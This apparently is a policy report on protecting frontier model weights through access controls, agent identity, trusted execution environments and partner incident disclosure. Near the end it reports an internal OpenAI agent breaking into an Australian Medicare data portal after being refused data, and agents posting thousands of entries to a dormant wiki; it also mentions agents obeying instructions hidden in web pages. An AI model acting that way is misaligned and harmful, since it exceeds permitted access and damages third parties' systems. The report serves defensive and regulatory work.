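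For the most sensitive actions, a second person has to approve the request. This blocks an insider who acts alone and an outsider who controls only one account. The Frontier Model Forum calls the practice quorum-based access and notes that it also reduces the risk of careless errors. The approver needs to see exactly what the requester wants to do, and the system should choose the approver. If the requester is one of 50 authorised people and the system picks at random from the other 49, a dishonest requester with one accomplice in that group has a 1 in 49 chance of getting the accomplice as approver.

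The researcher now receives a short-lived credential, usually a token, which is a string of characters that gives access to one resource for a limited time. A thief who finds an expired token in an old file cannot use it. Someone with a 15-minute token could copy less than 6% of a 2-terabyte model over the 1-gigabit connection from the previous section, as long as the transfer stops when the token expires.

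The US National Institute of Standards and Technology warns in *Back to the Future*, a post on identity for AI agents, that an ordinary token works for anyone who holds it. Developers can fix this by tying the token to a cryptographic key on the researcher's machine. They can also withhold the key that decrypts the weights until the receiving hardware provides proof of which code it is running.

The last step is to log who requested access, from which machine, for what purpose and with whose approval. The log can expose an employee who stays within her permissions but reads a little more each week than her project needs, though it doesn't block anything directly. SL2 requires the log to be kept in a store that accepts new records but doesn't let anyone edit old ones.

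### Ways around the checks

Some people can skip most of these steps. Experts told RAND that even companies with many layers of defence may give a few staff "break glass" access, which can include every relevant encryption key, for emergencies, administration or legal compliance. This access particularly worried RAND because some departments with it, such as legal teams, may know little about security. A sensible precaution would be to require two people for each use and to alert the security team every time.

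An attacker can also target the system that issues credentials. The SolarWinds hackers forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud, which gave them access to the affected organisations' resources there without a real user's login.

Contractors are another weak point because they hold valid access but often work on equipment the developer doesn't manage. The clearest recent case at an AI company is the Anthropic lapse of April 2026, when an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. The right remedy depends on how the group got in. Hardware keys and device checks work well against outsiders who steal a contractor's login. They do much less if the contractor lets the outsiders in, so the developer then has to rely on narrow permissions and on noticing unusual use.

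RAND describes how thieves stole customer data from the retailer Target by breaking into its heating and ventilation supplier, then using that supplier's access to Target's network. RAND's SL2 benchmark therefore calls for the security team to review every new supplier. Giving each contractor a personal account that expires with the contract would also help, because intruders can use forgotten accounts.

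### How much a second approver helps

A developer can reduce the number of people with access, require two of them to act together, or do both. To see why doing both is so effective, assume that each authorised person has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, whether through a stolen login, a bribe or a grudge, and that one person's compromise doesn't change anyone else's risk.

If each of 50 people independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. If any one of them can open the weights alone, this is also the chance of a usable breach.

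Under a two-person rule, the attacker needs at least two compromised people. The chance of exactly one is 50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹, or 30.6%. Subtracting this from the 39.5% chance of at least one leaves about an 8.9% chance of two or more.

| People with access | Chance of at least one compromise | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 25 | 22.2% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 26.4% |

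Cutting the group from 50 to 10 reduces the single-person risk about fourfold but the two-person risk about twentyfold, because the number of possible pairs falls from 1,225 to 45.

The 8.9% includes years when the two compromises happen months apart. If the security team finds and ends each one within a week, an attacker needs two compromises that overlap. Assuming they occur at random times, the risk for 50 people falls to about 0.5%. Fast detection therefore helps about as much as removing 40 people from the list, and it may cause less trouble for researchers.

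The 1% is only an illustration, and the independence assumption is probably wrong in most companies. If the requester and the approver log in on the same workstation, one piece of malware can capture both accounts. RAND's lowest level, SL1, prohibits sharing devices and accounts. Colleagues also receive the same phishing emails and run the same laptop software, so an attack that works on one is likely to work on another.

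Administrators are a bigger problem. Someone who can reset logins, register new hardware keys or change the approval rule can act as both people. One such administrator, also with a 1% chance of compromise, raises the risk for the ten-person group from 0.4% to 1.4%. Three administrators raise it to 3.4%, about eight times the original figure. A developer that wants the full benefit has to apply the two-person rule to the approval system as well.

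Approvers also have to pay attention. If they accept one malicious request in five without looking, the risk for 50 people rises from 8.9% to about 15%. It rises further if the attacker can try again after a refusal.

### What developers say they do

Frontier developers jointly endorse most of these measures. The Frontier Model Forum's brief, which draws on its members' publications and discussions with their security experts, recommends quorum-based access, phishing-resistant logins and no permanent credentials. It also advises companies to set up insider-threat programmes that keep accurate records of each person's permissions, monitor users for unusual behaviour, and train employees to recognise risks among their colleagues.

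The Forum says its advice may not suit every firm in every situation. The brief is good evidence of what developers consider sound practice, but it doesn't show that any particular member follows the advice.

Anthropic's ASL-3 report is more specific and describes a two-party rule. Because the ASL-3 standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, the company probably relies on the rule mainly against hijacked accounts and less determined employees. Neither document gives the number of people with access to the weights, and the calculation shows that the value of a two-party rule depends heavily on that number.

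### Giving software its own identity

A server that answers customers may have to load the model when nobody is there to touch a hardware key. The easy solution is an API key, in effect a long password that the program keeps in a file. According to NIST, such a key does not verify who is using it, often gives far more access than the program needs, and tends to be left unprotected in configuration files and logs. RAND cites a count of 5.5 unprotected secrets, such as keys and passwords, for every 1,000 code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub.

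Workload identity is a better solution. A workload is a running program, and a framework called SPIFFE gives each one a cryptographic identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), describes SPIFFE and its companion software SPIRE as one way to identify agents too. SPIRE checks hard-to-fake facts about the program, such as the machine it is running on, before issuing a short-lived certificate. A training job can then load one model for as long as the job lasts, and a thief who copies the program to another computer does not get a certificate. But someone who can alter the program before it starts can still run malicious code under its trusted identity.

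AI agents are harder to manage because nobody can list all their actions in advance. A payroll program needs the same records every month, so an administrator can work out its permissions once, but a coding agent may turn out to need another tool or database halfway through a task. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions are not fully predictable.

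### Agents that borrow a person's account

The quickest way to put an agent to work is to run it under an employee's account, where it can use everything the employee can. This makes the log unreliable. If an entry shows that a researcher opened a restricted training script, it would look the same whether she opened the script herself, she asked her agent to open it, the agent misunderstood her, or the agent followed malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

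An investigator then cannot tell whether to question the researcher, correct the agent or look for an outside attacker. This leaves an innocent employee unable to clear her name and lets a guilty one blame the software. Enterprise Security Tech, covering official guidance on agents, reports a similar concern that a compromised agent with excessive permissions can appear legitimate in audit logs. Borrowed accounts can also defeat the two-person rule if an agent using the approver's login can approve requests.

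The remedy is to give the agent its own identity and link it to the person it works for. The log then records which agent opened the script on the researcher's behalf. The agent can have narrower permissions than she does, and any agent it gives part of the job to can have narrower permissions still. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked NIST for this kind of record. They want logs to clearly distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did.

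Asking the person to approve each new step as well could produce too many requests, and NIST warns that people then start to click "allow" without reading them. Criminals already exploit this habit by sending login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim accepts one. Approving a whole plan in advance reduces interruptions, but the person then has to judge the plan before seeing how the agent carries it out.

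A separate identity also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. NIST notes that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still gain more access by exploiting a software flaw or finding an abandoned credential. A reader commented under the post that every authorisation can be valid while the agent gradually departs from what its user originally allowed.

Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) on 1 May with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The guidance recommends giving each agent a distinct identity and continuously authenticating its interactions, according to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. In its summary, the ACSC also tells organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks. Frontier developers whose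 agents work on the infrastructure that trains new models have already gone well beyond that limit.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Its February 2026 concept paper proposed a project to demonstrate agent identity with commercially available technology. Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the paper used "AI". The page offers a summary of the responses and still invites comments, but NIST has not yet published a draft project description.

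The project is meant to produce a practice guide with worked examples. Its first phase covers agents inside a company and excludes those from untrusted outside sources. A legislator who wants to require agent identity can therefore cite established standards for parts of the problem, but NIST has not yet finished a guide that combines them.

### Verified access for outside users

Developers also restrict a model's most dangerous abilities to customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. A security researcher and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in a piece of software, and the developer often can't tell from the wording of the request which of them is asking.

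OpenAI has tightened its checks in stages. In April 2025 it introduced verification for organisations that use its models through the API. An analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) pointed out that this verified the organisation, not its individual users. OpenAI now also runs Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak Access, which has tiers named Blue and Red, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*.

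Individual applicants go through a government ID check and a "know your customer" check, the kind banks use to confirm their clients' identities. Since 1 September 2026 they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, as described in Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who don't set one up return to standard model access. The passkey makes sense because a criminal could otherwise avoid the ID check by using a phished password to get into an approved account.

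Organisations must identify themselves and explain their professional use. OpenAI says in *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber* that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse and that they work alongside its other cyber safeguards. Identity checks discourage people who want to stay anonymous but cannot stop a verified person from misusing the model later. An intelligence service can also supply a convincing front company. The checks probably work best against amateurs and ordinary criminals.

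OpenAI also requires customers to cover its costs, without the usual limit on liability, if someone uses their approved credentials in breach of the programme's terms and a third party makes a claim. Government bodies that cannot legally accept this term are exempt. The clause gives customers a strong reason to guard their credentials, but a small security firm may find the risk too large to accept.

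Applicants also give up privacy, because the developer learns their legal names and what security work they do. If these records leaked, attackers would have a list of people with access to powerful hacking tools. Some security researchers work under pseudonyms for their own safety, and they would have to disclose their legal names to the developer to join.

Other honest users may fail the check. OpenAI's help page *API Organization Verification* lists reasons for rejection that include expired or damaged documents, a selfie that doesn't match the ID photo, and an organisation that doesn't meet the eligibility rules. Staff cannot override a result, and OpenAI does not explain individual decisions further. Some applicants may be able to retry or appeal, and those who fail keep the access they already had.

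These rules apply to OpenAI's general programming interface, not to Daybreak, but any large identity programme is likely to make similar mistakes. The people most likely to be excluded include volunteers who maintain widely used software and have no employer to vouch for them, though their projects may need the defensive help as much as any company's.

A developer could reduce these problems by deleting identity documents after the check and having a person review disputed rejections. Giving detailed reasons for a rejection is harder, because an explanation that helps an honest applicant correct a mistake also helps a dishonest one prepare a better application.

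## Protecting weights in use with trusted execution environments

Encryption protects model weights while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but it is still too immature for large models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the frontier developer Anthropic.

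On an ordinary server, the decrypted weights sit in memory, where an administrator, a compromised hypervisor or someone with physical access may be able to read them. Identity checks on the weight file don't stop these attackers, who never have to request the file. This gap matters most when the server belongs to someone other than the developer, such as a cloud host or a customer.

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are meant to protect model weights while they are in use. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the operating system never holds, and turns off debugging tools that would let someone look inside. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single program and had little memory. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, so developers can run mostly ordinary software in them.

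### From start-up to encrypted answer

To run its model in a cloud company's data centre, a developer can first encrypt the weights and put the decryption key in a key management service, which stores keys and controls who may use them. The encrypted file can then stay in ordinary cloud storage.

When the protected machine starts, it records the software it loads. Each stage of start-up computes a hash of the next one, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. The hardware combines these hashes into a single running value. If M is the value so far and C is the next component, the new value is H(M ‖ H(C)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Malicious software that loads late cannot erase its own entry or any other component's, since nobody knows how to reverse a good hash function.

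The processor then signs the final value to produce the attestation. Certificates link the signing key to the manufacturer. The attestation also contains a public key that the TEE has just generated, and it should include a random number chosen by the verifier so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. The graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model signs a separate report with a key that its manufacturer fused into the chip.

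The verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with those of the approved software. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a service the company runs that does this for the GPU and the main processor together. A careful verifier also rejects firmware versions with known flaws.

If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weight key with the TEE's new public key and sends it to the TEE. The cloud company carries this message but cannot read it, because only the TEE has the matching private key. The TEE decrypts the weight key, uses it to decrypt the weights, and loads the model.

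Users can get similar protection for their conversations. A user's software checks the attestation and opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE, so the operator cannot see the prompt or the answer. If the channel ends at the operator's front-end server instead, the weights remain protected but the operator can read the conversation.

All of this checking usually happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to individual requests.

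### Who controls the key

A TEE protects the weights only as well as the key service protects the decryption key. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient choice, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker could get around it. An attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account on Amazon's cloud can find the encrypted weights, edit the key service's rules and grant themselves permission to decrypt, all without attacking the TEE.

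A developer can run the key service on its own machine, which prevents that attack, but the developer must then secure the service and its connection. Alternatively, it can run the service inside the TEE, so the key never leaves the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this. Some current TEEs make this difficult because they have no permanent storage for the key.

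Old software is another danger. If the developer replaces a flawed program but forgets to remove the old version from the approved list, an attacker can start the old version, pass attestation and use the flaw to take the weights. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to decrypt the model.

Someone also has to decide whether a program deserves approval. Reading the source code helps, but an attacker who controls the computer that turns it into a working program can add malicious code. Reproducible builds guard against this by having two parties build the program separately and check that the results are identical. Many build processes produce small differences each time, so developers may have to rework them first.

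Even a sound program can behave differently with different settings. The security firm Trail of Bits stressed this problem in its audit of WhatsApp's TEE-based AI service, according to Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If the measurement leaves out a setting that controls logging, for example, an operator can turn logging on without changing the attestation.

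### Bringing accelerators inside

AI accelerators, mostly GPUs, do nearly all the arithmetic in a large model. They are separate chips from the main processor, so a TEE on that processor doesn't automatically cover them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include them.

With native support, the accelerator has its own isolation, decryption and attestation. It can hold the weight key, so that the main processor only passes along data it cannot read. Alternatively, a TEE on the main processor can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for the accelerator, which requires TEEs on both chips. NVIDIA's GPUs use this second approach.

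Bridging is for accelerators without such features. Either the hardware allows only the processor's TEE to communicate with the accelerator, or the operator treats the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the TEE. Data then travels unencrypted between the processor and the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this "is not airtight" and may be open to side-channel attacks, which work out secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Either arrangement could satisfy a law that simply required "a TEE", so a regulator would need to ask which one a developer uses.

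The paper treats the accelerator as a single device and leaves out the links between accelerators. Frontier models need many accelerators that constantly send partial results to each other.

*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's Hopper generation isolates a group of up to eight GPUs but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts those links. The switch that connects the GPUs also moves outside the trusted boundary. This improves security, but the switch can no longer add up the GPUs' results, so the GPUs must do that themselves.

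Connections between servers are harder to protect. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data directly through their network cards. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's protected mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the main processor at each end. The paper does not measure how much this slows a model that spans several servers. A newer standard, TDISP, would let the GPU and network card join the TEE directly, but the hardware and drivers Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it.

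Asad and Grunseid measured 183 gigabytes of usable memory on each B200, a Blackwell GPU, so a server with eight of them has 1,464 gigabytes. The 2-terabyte model from the earlier traffic-limit example would not fit in one server, even before leaving room for users' conversations. Stored at one byte per parameter instead of two, the model would take up 1 terabyte and fit.

### Slowdowns when a model answers users

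Protected mode hardly slows the arithmetic inside a GPU. The delays come when commands or data move between chips. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, found that sending one command to a B200 took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in protected mode. A model may need many commands for each step of its answer.

For example, in one test a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model ran on widely used serving software that sent about 185 commands per step. At 12.25 extra microseconds per command, protection should add about 2.27 milliseconds to each step. A step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection, so the expected time with protection was 6.78 milliseconds. The measured time was 6.79 milliseconds, which reduced the model's output per second by about a third.

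Developers can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it as a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, protection made each step 2.41 times as long without recording and 1.04 times as long with it. Serving more users at once also reduces the relative slowdown, because each step takes longer and the fixed delay becomes a smaller share of it.

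Published measurements of inference (running a finished model) vary widely for these reasons. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) measured throughput losses of 4–8% on NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper GPU, and the losses shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the later H200.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured larger losses. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models, calculated as percentages of protected throughput. As percentages of normal throughput, the measure used in the table below, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

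| Test | Hardware | Model and conditions | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Inference at various batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 simultaneous requests | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers, tuned software | 1.5% |
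| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers, tuned software | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6, software not adapted to protected mode | 30–48% |

The low and high figures are compatible because NVIDIA's test used serving software adapted for protected mode, while Verma and Drean's Kimi test did not. When Verma and Drean tried adapted software with another model, the delay between tokens rose by as little as 1%. NVIDIA sells TEE hardware, and Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil, runs its models in TEEs, so both companies have a commercial interest in the technology. Tinfoil therefore had little reason to exaggerate the slowdown, which makes its high figures more credible.

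A model may run in a TEE without code changes, as NVIDIA advertises, but a developer that makes none could lose a third of its output.

The loss also depends on the kind of request. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight GPUs, it fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens to 1.1% for answers of 2,048. Reading the prompt requires a burst of traffic between the GPUs, which makes up a smaller share of the total work when the answer is longer.

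They attribute the remaining loss to encryption on the links. Verma and Drean doubt that encryption is the main cause of the delay, because Hopper doesn't encrypt its links and had a similar delay. Each exchange between GPUs took about 9–13 microseconds longer on Hopper and 10–15 longer on Blackwell. They suspect that NVIDIA's closed firmware adds a fixed amount of work to each exchange. If they are right, NVIDIA might be able to reduce the delay, but outsiders probably cannot.

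### Slowdowns in training

Trusted execution environments usually slow training more than inference because GPUs exchange so much data during training. In Asad and Grunseid's test on eight B200s, a training step for a 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 seconds without it, a 13% increase. The increase was 24% when both runs used a less precise number format that normally speeds up training.

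Verma and Drean measured how much throughput fine-tuning lost. For Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s, the loss was 21.0% when adjusting all the weights and 29.7% when adjusting only a small added set. For Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s, the losses were 18.0% and 32.3%, respectively. Adjusting only the small set lost a larger share of throughput because it involves less arithmetic but nearly as much coordination.

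Older results were far worse. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) reports that training steps on four protected GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average. GPT-2-XL was still 3.03 times slower after tuning. The hardware and training method differed from those in the 2026 tests, so better technology accounts for only part of the improvement.

None of the 2026 training tests used more than eight GPUs, so they provide little evidence about frontier training runs, where thousands of servers have to exchange data over the network.

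### What a percentage means for a fleet

If a TEE reduces each accelerator's output by a fraction x, a fleet of N accelerators has to grow to N ÷ (1 − x) to keep the same total output. With 100,000 accelerators and a 5% loss, that is 100,000 ÷ 0.95, or about 105,260. The developer needs about 5,260 more accelerators rather than 5,000 because the added ones also lose 5% of their output.

| Output lost | Extra accelerators for a fleet of 100,000 |
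|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1,523 |
| 5% | 5,263 |
| 15% | 17,647 |
| 35% | 53,846 |

Software accounts for most of the difference between the first and last rows. A legislator who hears that TEEs add an overhead of "a few per cent" should therefore ask whether the developer's own serving software can achieve that.

The extra hardware needed also depends on whether the overhead is measured in time or throughput. A developer needs 13% more accelerators to offset a step that takes 13% longer, but 14.9% more to offset a 13% loss of throughput.

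The calculation assumes that the whole fleet is busy and that output grows in proportion to the number of accelerators. Proportional scaling is a reasonable assumption for inference, where each server can handle separate requests, but optimistic for training, where adding accelerators also adds communication. Extra hardware may not restore response times. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the first token took 21.8% longer to arrive with the smaller model and 27.8% longer with the larger one.

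### Attacks by people with access to the hardware

RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide, repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". Research published in 2025 contradicts that claim.

That autumn, academic teams disclosed three attacks called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three are memory-bus interposition attacks, in which someone with physical access puts a device between a server's processor and its memory. The equipment cost about $50 for Battering RAM and under $1,000 for each of the others. The first two worked on servers with older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail worked on DDR5, the type used with Intel's TDX and AMD's newer processors.

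WireTap and TEE.fail could recover attestation keys, which is more serious than reading one server's memory. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can make an ordinary computer look like a genuine TEE, and a key service that accepts the false attestation will send it the key that decrypts the weights. TEE.fail showed that a stolen key could also undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection, because that protection relies on the CPU's attestation.

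Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. This limit is reasonable for a company renting space in a well-guarded data centre, but less satisfactory for a developer that wants to protect its weights from the data centre's owner.

The equipment is within the $1,000 budget that RAND assigns to an amateur, although the attacker also needs expertise and undisturbed access to the server. Locks, cameras and rules against working alone near the machines therefore remain necessary. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND expects TEEs at SL4 and SL5 to protect against physical attacks. If a manufacturer excludes such attacks from its product's threat model, a developer using that product can meet this condition only by adding its own protection.

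Some attacks need only software, including earlier side-channel attacks such as Foreshadow, which exploited the shortcuts that processors take to run faster. Manufacturers can often patch these flaws, but the patches may slow the processor, and they don't help if the verifier still accepts unpatched versions.

### What gets past a working TEE

A TEE runs approved code as written, including any bugs. If the code that reads users' requests has a bug, an attacker may be able to take control of the program from outside and read the weights. Attestation will still succeed, because the program is the one the developer approved. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the program small and removing tools it doesn't need, such as remote login.

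A TEE also does little to stop a model from misusing its permitted network access, or to stop users from training a copy on the model's answers. The developer still needs network limits and monitoring.

Protected mode may make some monitoring harder. NVIDIA turns off detailed GPU profiling in this mode because it could leak protected data. Verma and Drean mention that some tools for studying a model's internal activity could not use recorded command sequences, and running without those sequences added 25–35 percentage points to the delay in their tests. OpenAI's probes, described earlier, also examine internal activity, so a developer that relies on similar methods should test them in a TEE before moving its models there.

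The machine's owner can still shut it down or cut its connection. The summary of NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists availability attacks, application flaws, and the security of outside networks and storage among the things the design does not cover.

Finally, a TEE does not protect unencrypted copies left on training servers or in backups. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying such copies once the encrypted version is ready. Frontier developers may be reluctant to do this while researchers are still working on the model.

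### Letting outsiders check a developer's claims

Attestation can also help outsiders check a developer's claims. Suppose a developer promises that every request passes through a filter for dangerous biology questions. A regulator could review the source code, build the program to get its hash, and ask the developer's servers for fresh attestations. If the hashes match, the regulator has evidence that those servers started the reviewed program, without having to read anyone's conversations or obtain the weights.

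Attestation could also show that the model being served is the one an evaluator tested, if it covers a hash of the weights. The hashing scheme has to be specified carefully, since a poor one could give two different models the same hash.

Gloria Z argues that developers have commercial reasons to build much of this anyway. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil have published TEE-based designs that let a user's device check a server before sending private data. A regulator could use largely the same checks, which would be cheaper and less intrusive than sending inspectors to read logs.

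But she also gives the sceptics' case in detail. Attestation moves trust from the developer to the chip manufacturer. Anyone with the manufacturer's certificate keys could produce valid attestations for software that never ran. Outsiders cannot easily inspect how a company designs its chips or handles those keys, and she considers this the biggest problem. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan may help, but manufacturing remains difficult to check.

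The developer being checked may also own the building that houses the hardware, so it can take its time attacking it. Under an international treaty, a government might help with the attack or pressure a domestic chip manufacturer.

Sceptics can also point out that an attestation describes only the machine that produced it. A developer could show a regulator a thousand compliant servers and run something else on another. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Hiding 1% of that capacity would give the developer 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, the developer would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict training threshold in a treaty proposed by MIRI, in about 116 days.

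Inspectors could look for undeclared work by comparing declared activity with power use and network traffic, or by rerunning a random sample of declared jobs. They could also have a GPU do a quick calculation with the weights it is supposed to have in memory, which it could not finish in time if the weights weren't there. Researchers have so far tried TEE-based verification mostly with small models, so nobody knows how well these methods would work in a frontier data centre.

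The sceptics are right about treaties between rival states, where cheating could be worth billions of dollars and the cheater controls the hardware. Their case is weaker when a domestic regulator wants to check a specific promise, because a company that tampers with its own processors to deceive the regulator risks prosecution and needs several employees to keep quiet. In that setting, attestation is useful evidence of what particular servers are running, though it does not prove that nothing else is happening.

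### What could be compulsory now

For models that fit in one server, inference on a partner's hardware is the best candidate for an immediate requirement. A rule could allow a developer to release the weight key to a partner's machine only after verifying the machine's attestation. The hardware is available, since NVIDIA supports protected groups of eight GPUs on Hopper and Blackwell. Measured performance losses are small with suitable software, and the benefit is greatest where the developer doesn't control the building.

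Such a rule should describe the function rather than a particular company's product, because some developers use other chips. To cover the weaknesses described above, it would also need to require the developer to control the key service, promptly withdraw approval from flawed software, and record each key release. The partner should guard the servers against physical tampering. NVIDIA says that its technology does not by itself certify a workload.

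A survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, found that 18% of organisations already had the technology in production and 57% were piloting it, VentureBeat reported. These figures cover businesses in general, whose workloads are mostly far smaller than a frontier model.

A developer's own inference servers could follow after a transition period, which would give the developer time to adapt its software. Attestation for regulators could start at the same stage, as a pilot limited to a few easily defined claims.

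Fine-tuning inside a trusted execution environment is technically possible on a single server, but performance losses of 18–32% make a general requirement hard to justify. A narrower rule might make sense for the most sensitive variants, such as models with their refusals removed, because developers need fewer copies of them.

Protecting models that span several servers will probably require new hardware. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 puts 72 GPUs in one protected group, enough for much larger models. Manufacturers were preparing systems for customers in autumn 2026, according to Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026). NVIDIA promises nearly normal speed, but all the measurements cited above come from earlier generations.

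TEEs are further from being practical for large training runs. A run on 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,389 of these 72-GPU racks, which would still have to exchange data over a network. A law that required TEEs for frontier training today would force developers either to accept an unmeasured slowdown or to seek an exemption. Until TEEs can include the network connections and someone has tested them at scale, legislators would do better to require strong isolation and access controls for training and set a date for reviewing the hardware.

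## Telling partners about access and incidents

When the other controls fail, somebody has to warn the people affected, such as the website owner whose server an agent has entered or the evaluation firm whose login a thief is using. Rules about such warnings can be called "partner disclosure", though the term has no settled legal meaning. To require it, a legislature would have to decide who keeps a record of access, which events trigger a notice, how soon the notice is due, what it contains, who receives it and which details stay confidential.

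### The parts of a disclosure duty

A developer needs to know who its partners are to warn them about an incident. An access register would list each outside organisation, the models it can reach, any safeguards removed for it, the date its access ends and an emergency contact. It would also record the level of access. *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends the shared terms black-box, grey-box and white-box for these levels. Broadly, a black-box user can only send prompts and read answers, a white-box user can examine the model's internals, and grey-box access is somewhere between.

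The trigger is harder to write, because a rule limited to stolen weights or physical injury would miss most of the incidents of 2026. For example, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the company treated this as misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) rather than as a security incident. According to Reuters, OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks without disclosing it.

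A rule could require notice whenever a model acts on someone else's system without permission, whether or not the developer knows of any damage. That would cover the wiki as well as the more serious break-ins, and it would be more workable than a rule covering all unexpected behaviour, which would produce more notices than anyone could read.

Notification deadlines usually run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, since it can't report what it hasn't noticed. This means a company that looks less carefully faces fewer deadlines, so a duty to notify works best alongside a duty to monitor.

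The first notice should cover what happened and when, which systems it happened on, what weakness allowed it, and what the sender still doesn't know. Exact times and network addresses are especially useful because the recipient can search its own logs for them.

Recipients need different details because they can do different things with them:

- A partner can cancel a login or stop a test.
- An injured third party can close the hole and check what else came through it.
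- A regulator can compare reports and notice that several companies have the same problem.
- The public can judge whether a developer deserves trust, but usually cannot fix anything.

A prompt report to a regulator may therefore do nothing for the owner of the damaged system.

A detailed notice would also help an attacker if it leaked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving full audit reports to company boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and summaries or redacted versions to everyone else. The same division would suit incident notices, except that the injured party also needs every detail about its own system.

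### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for aggregate health data run by the agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the government's response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in November.

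| Date (Australian eastern time) | Event | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia at 2.42am | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email at 2.12pm | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
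| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

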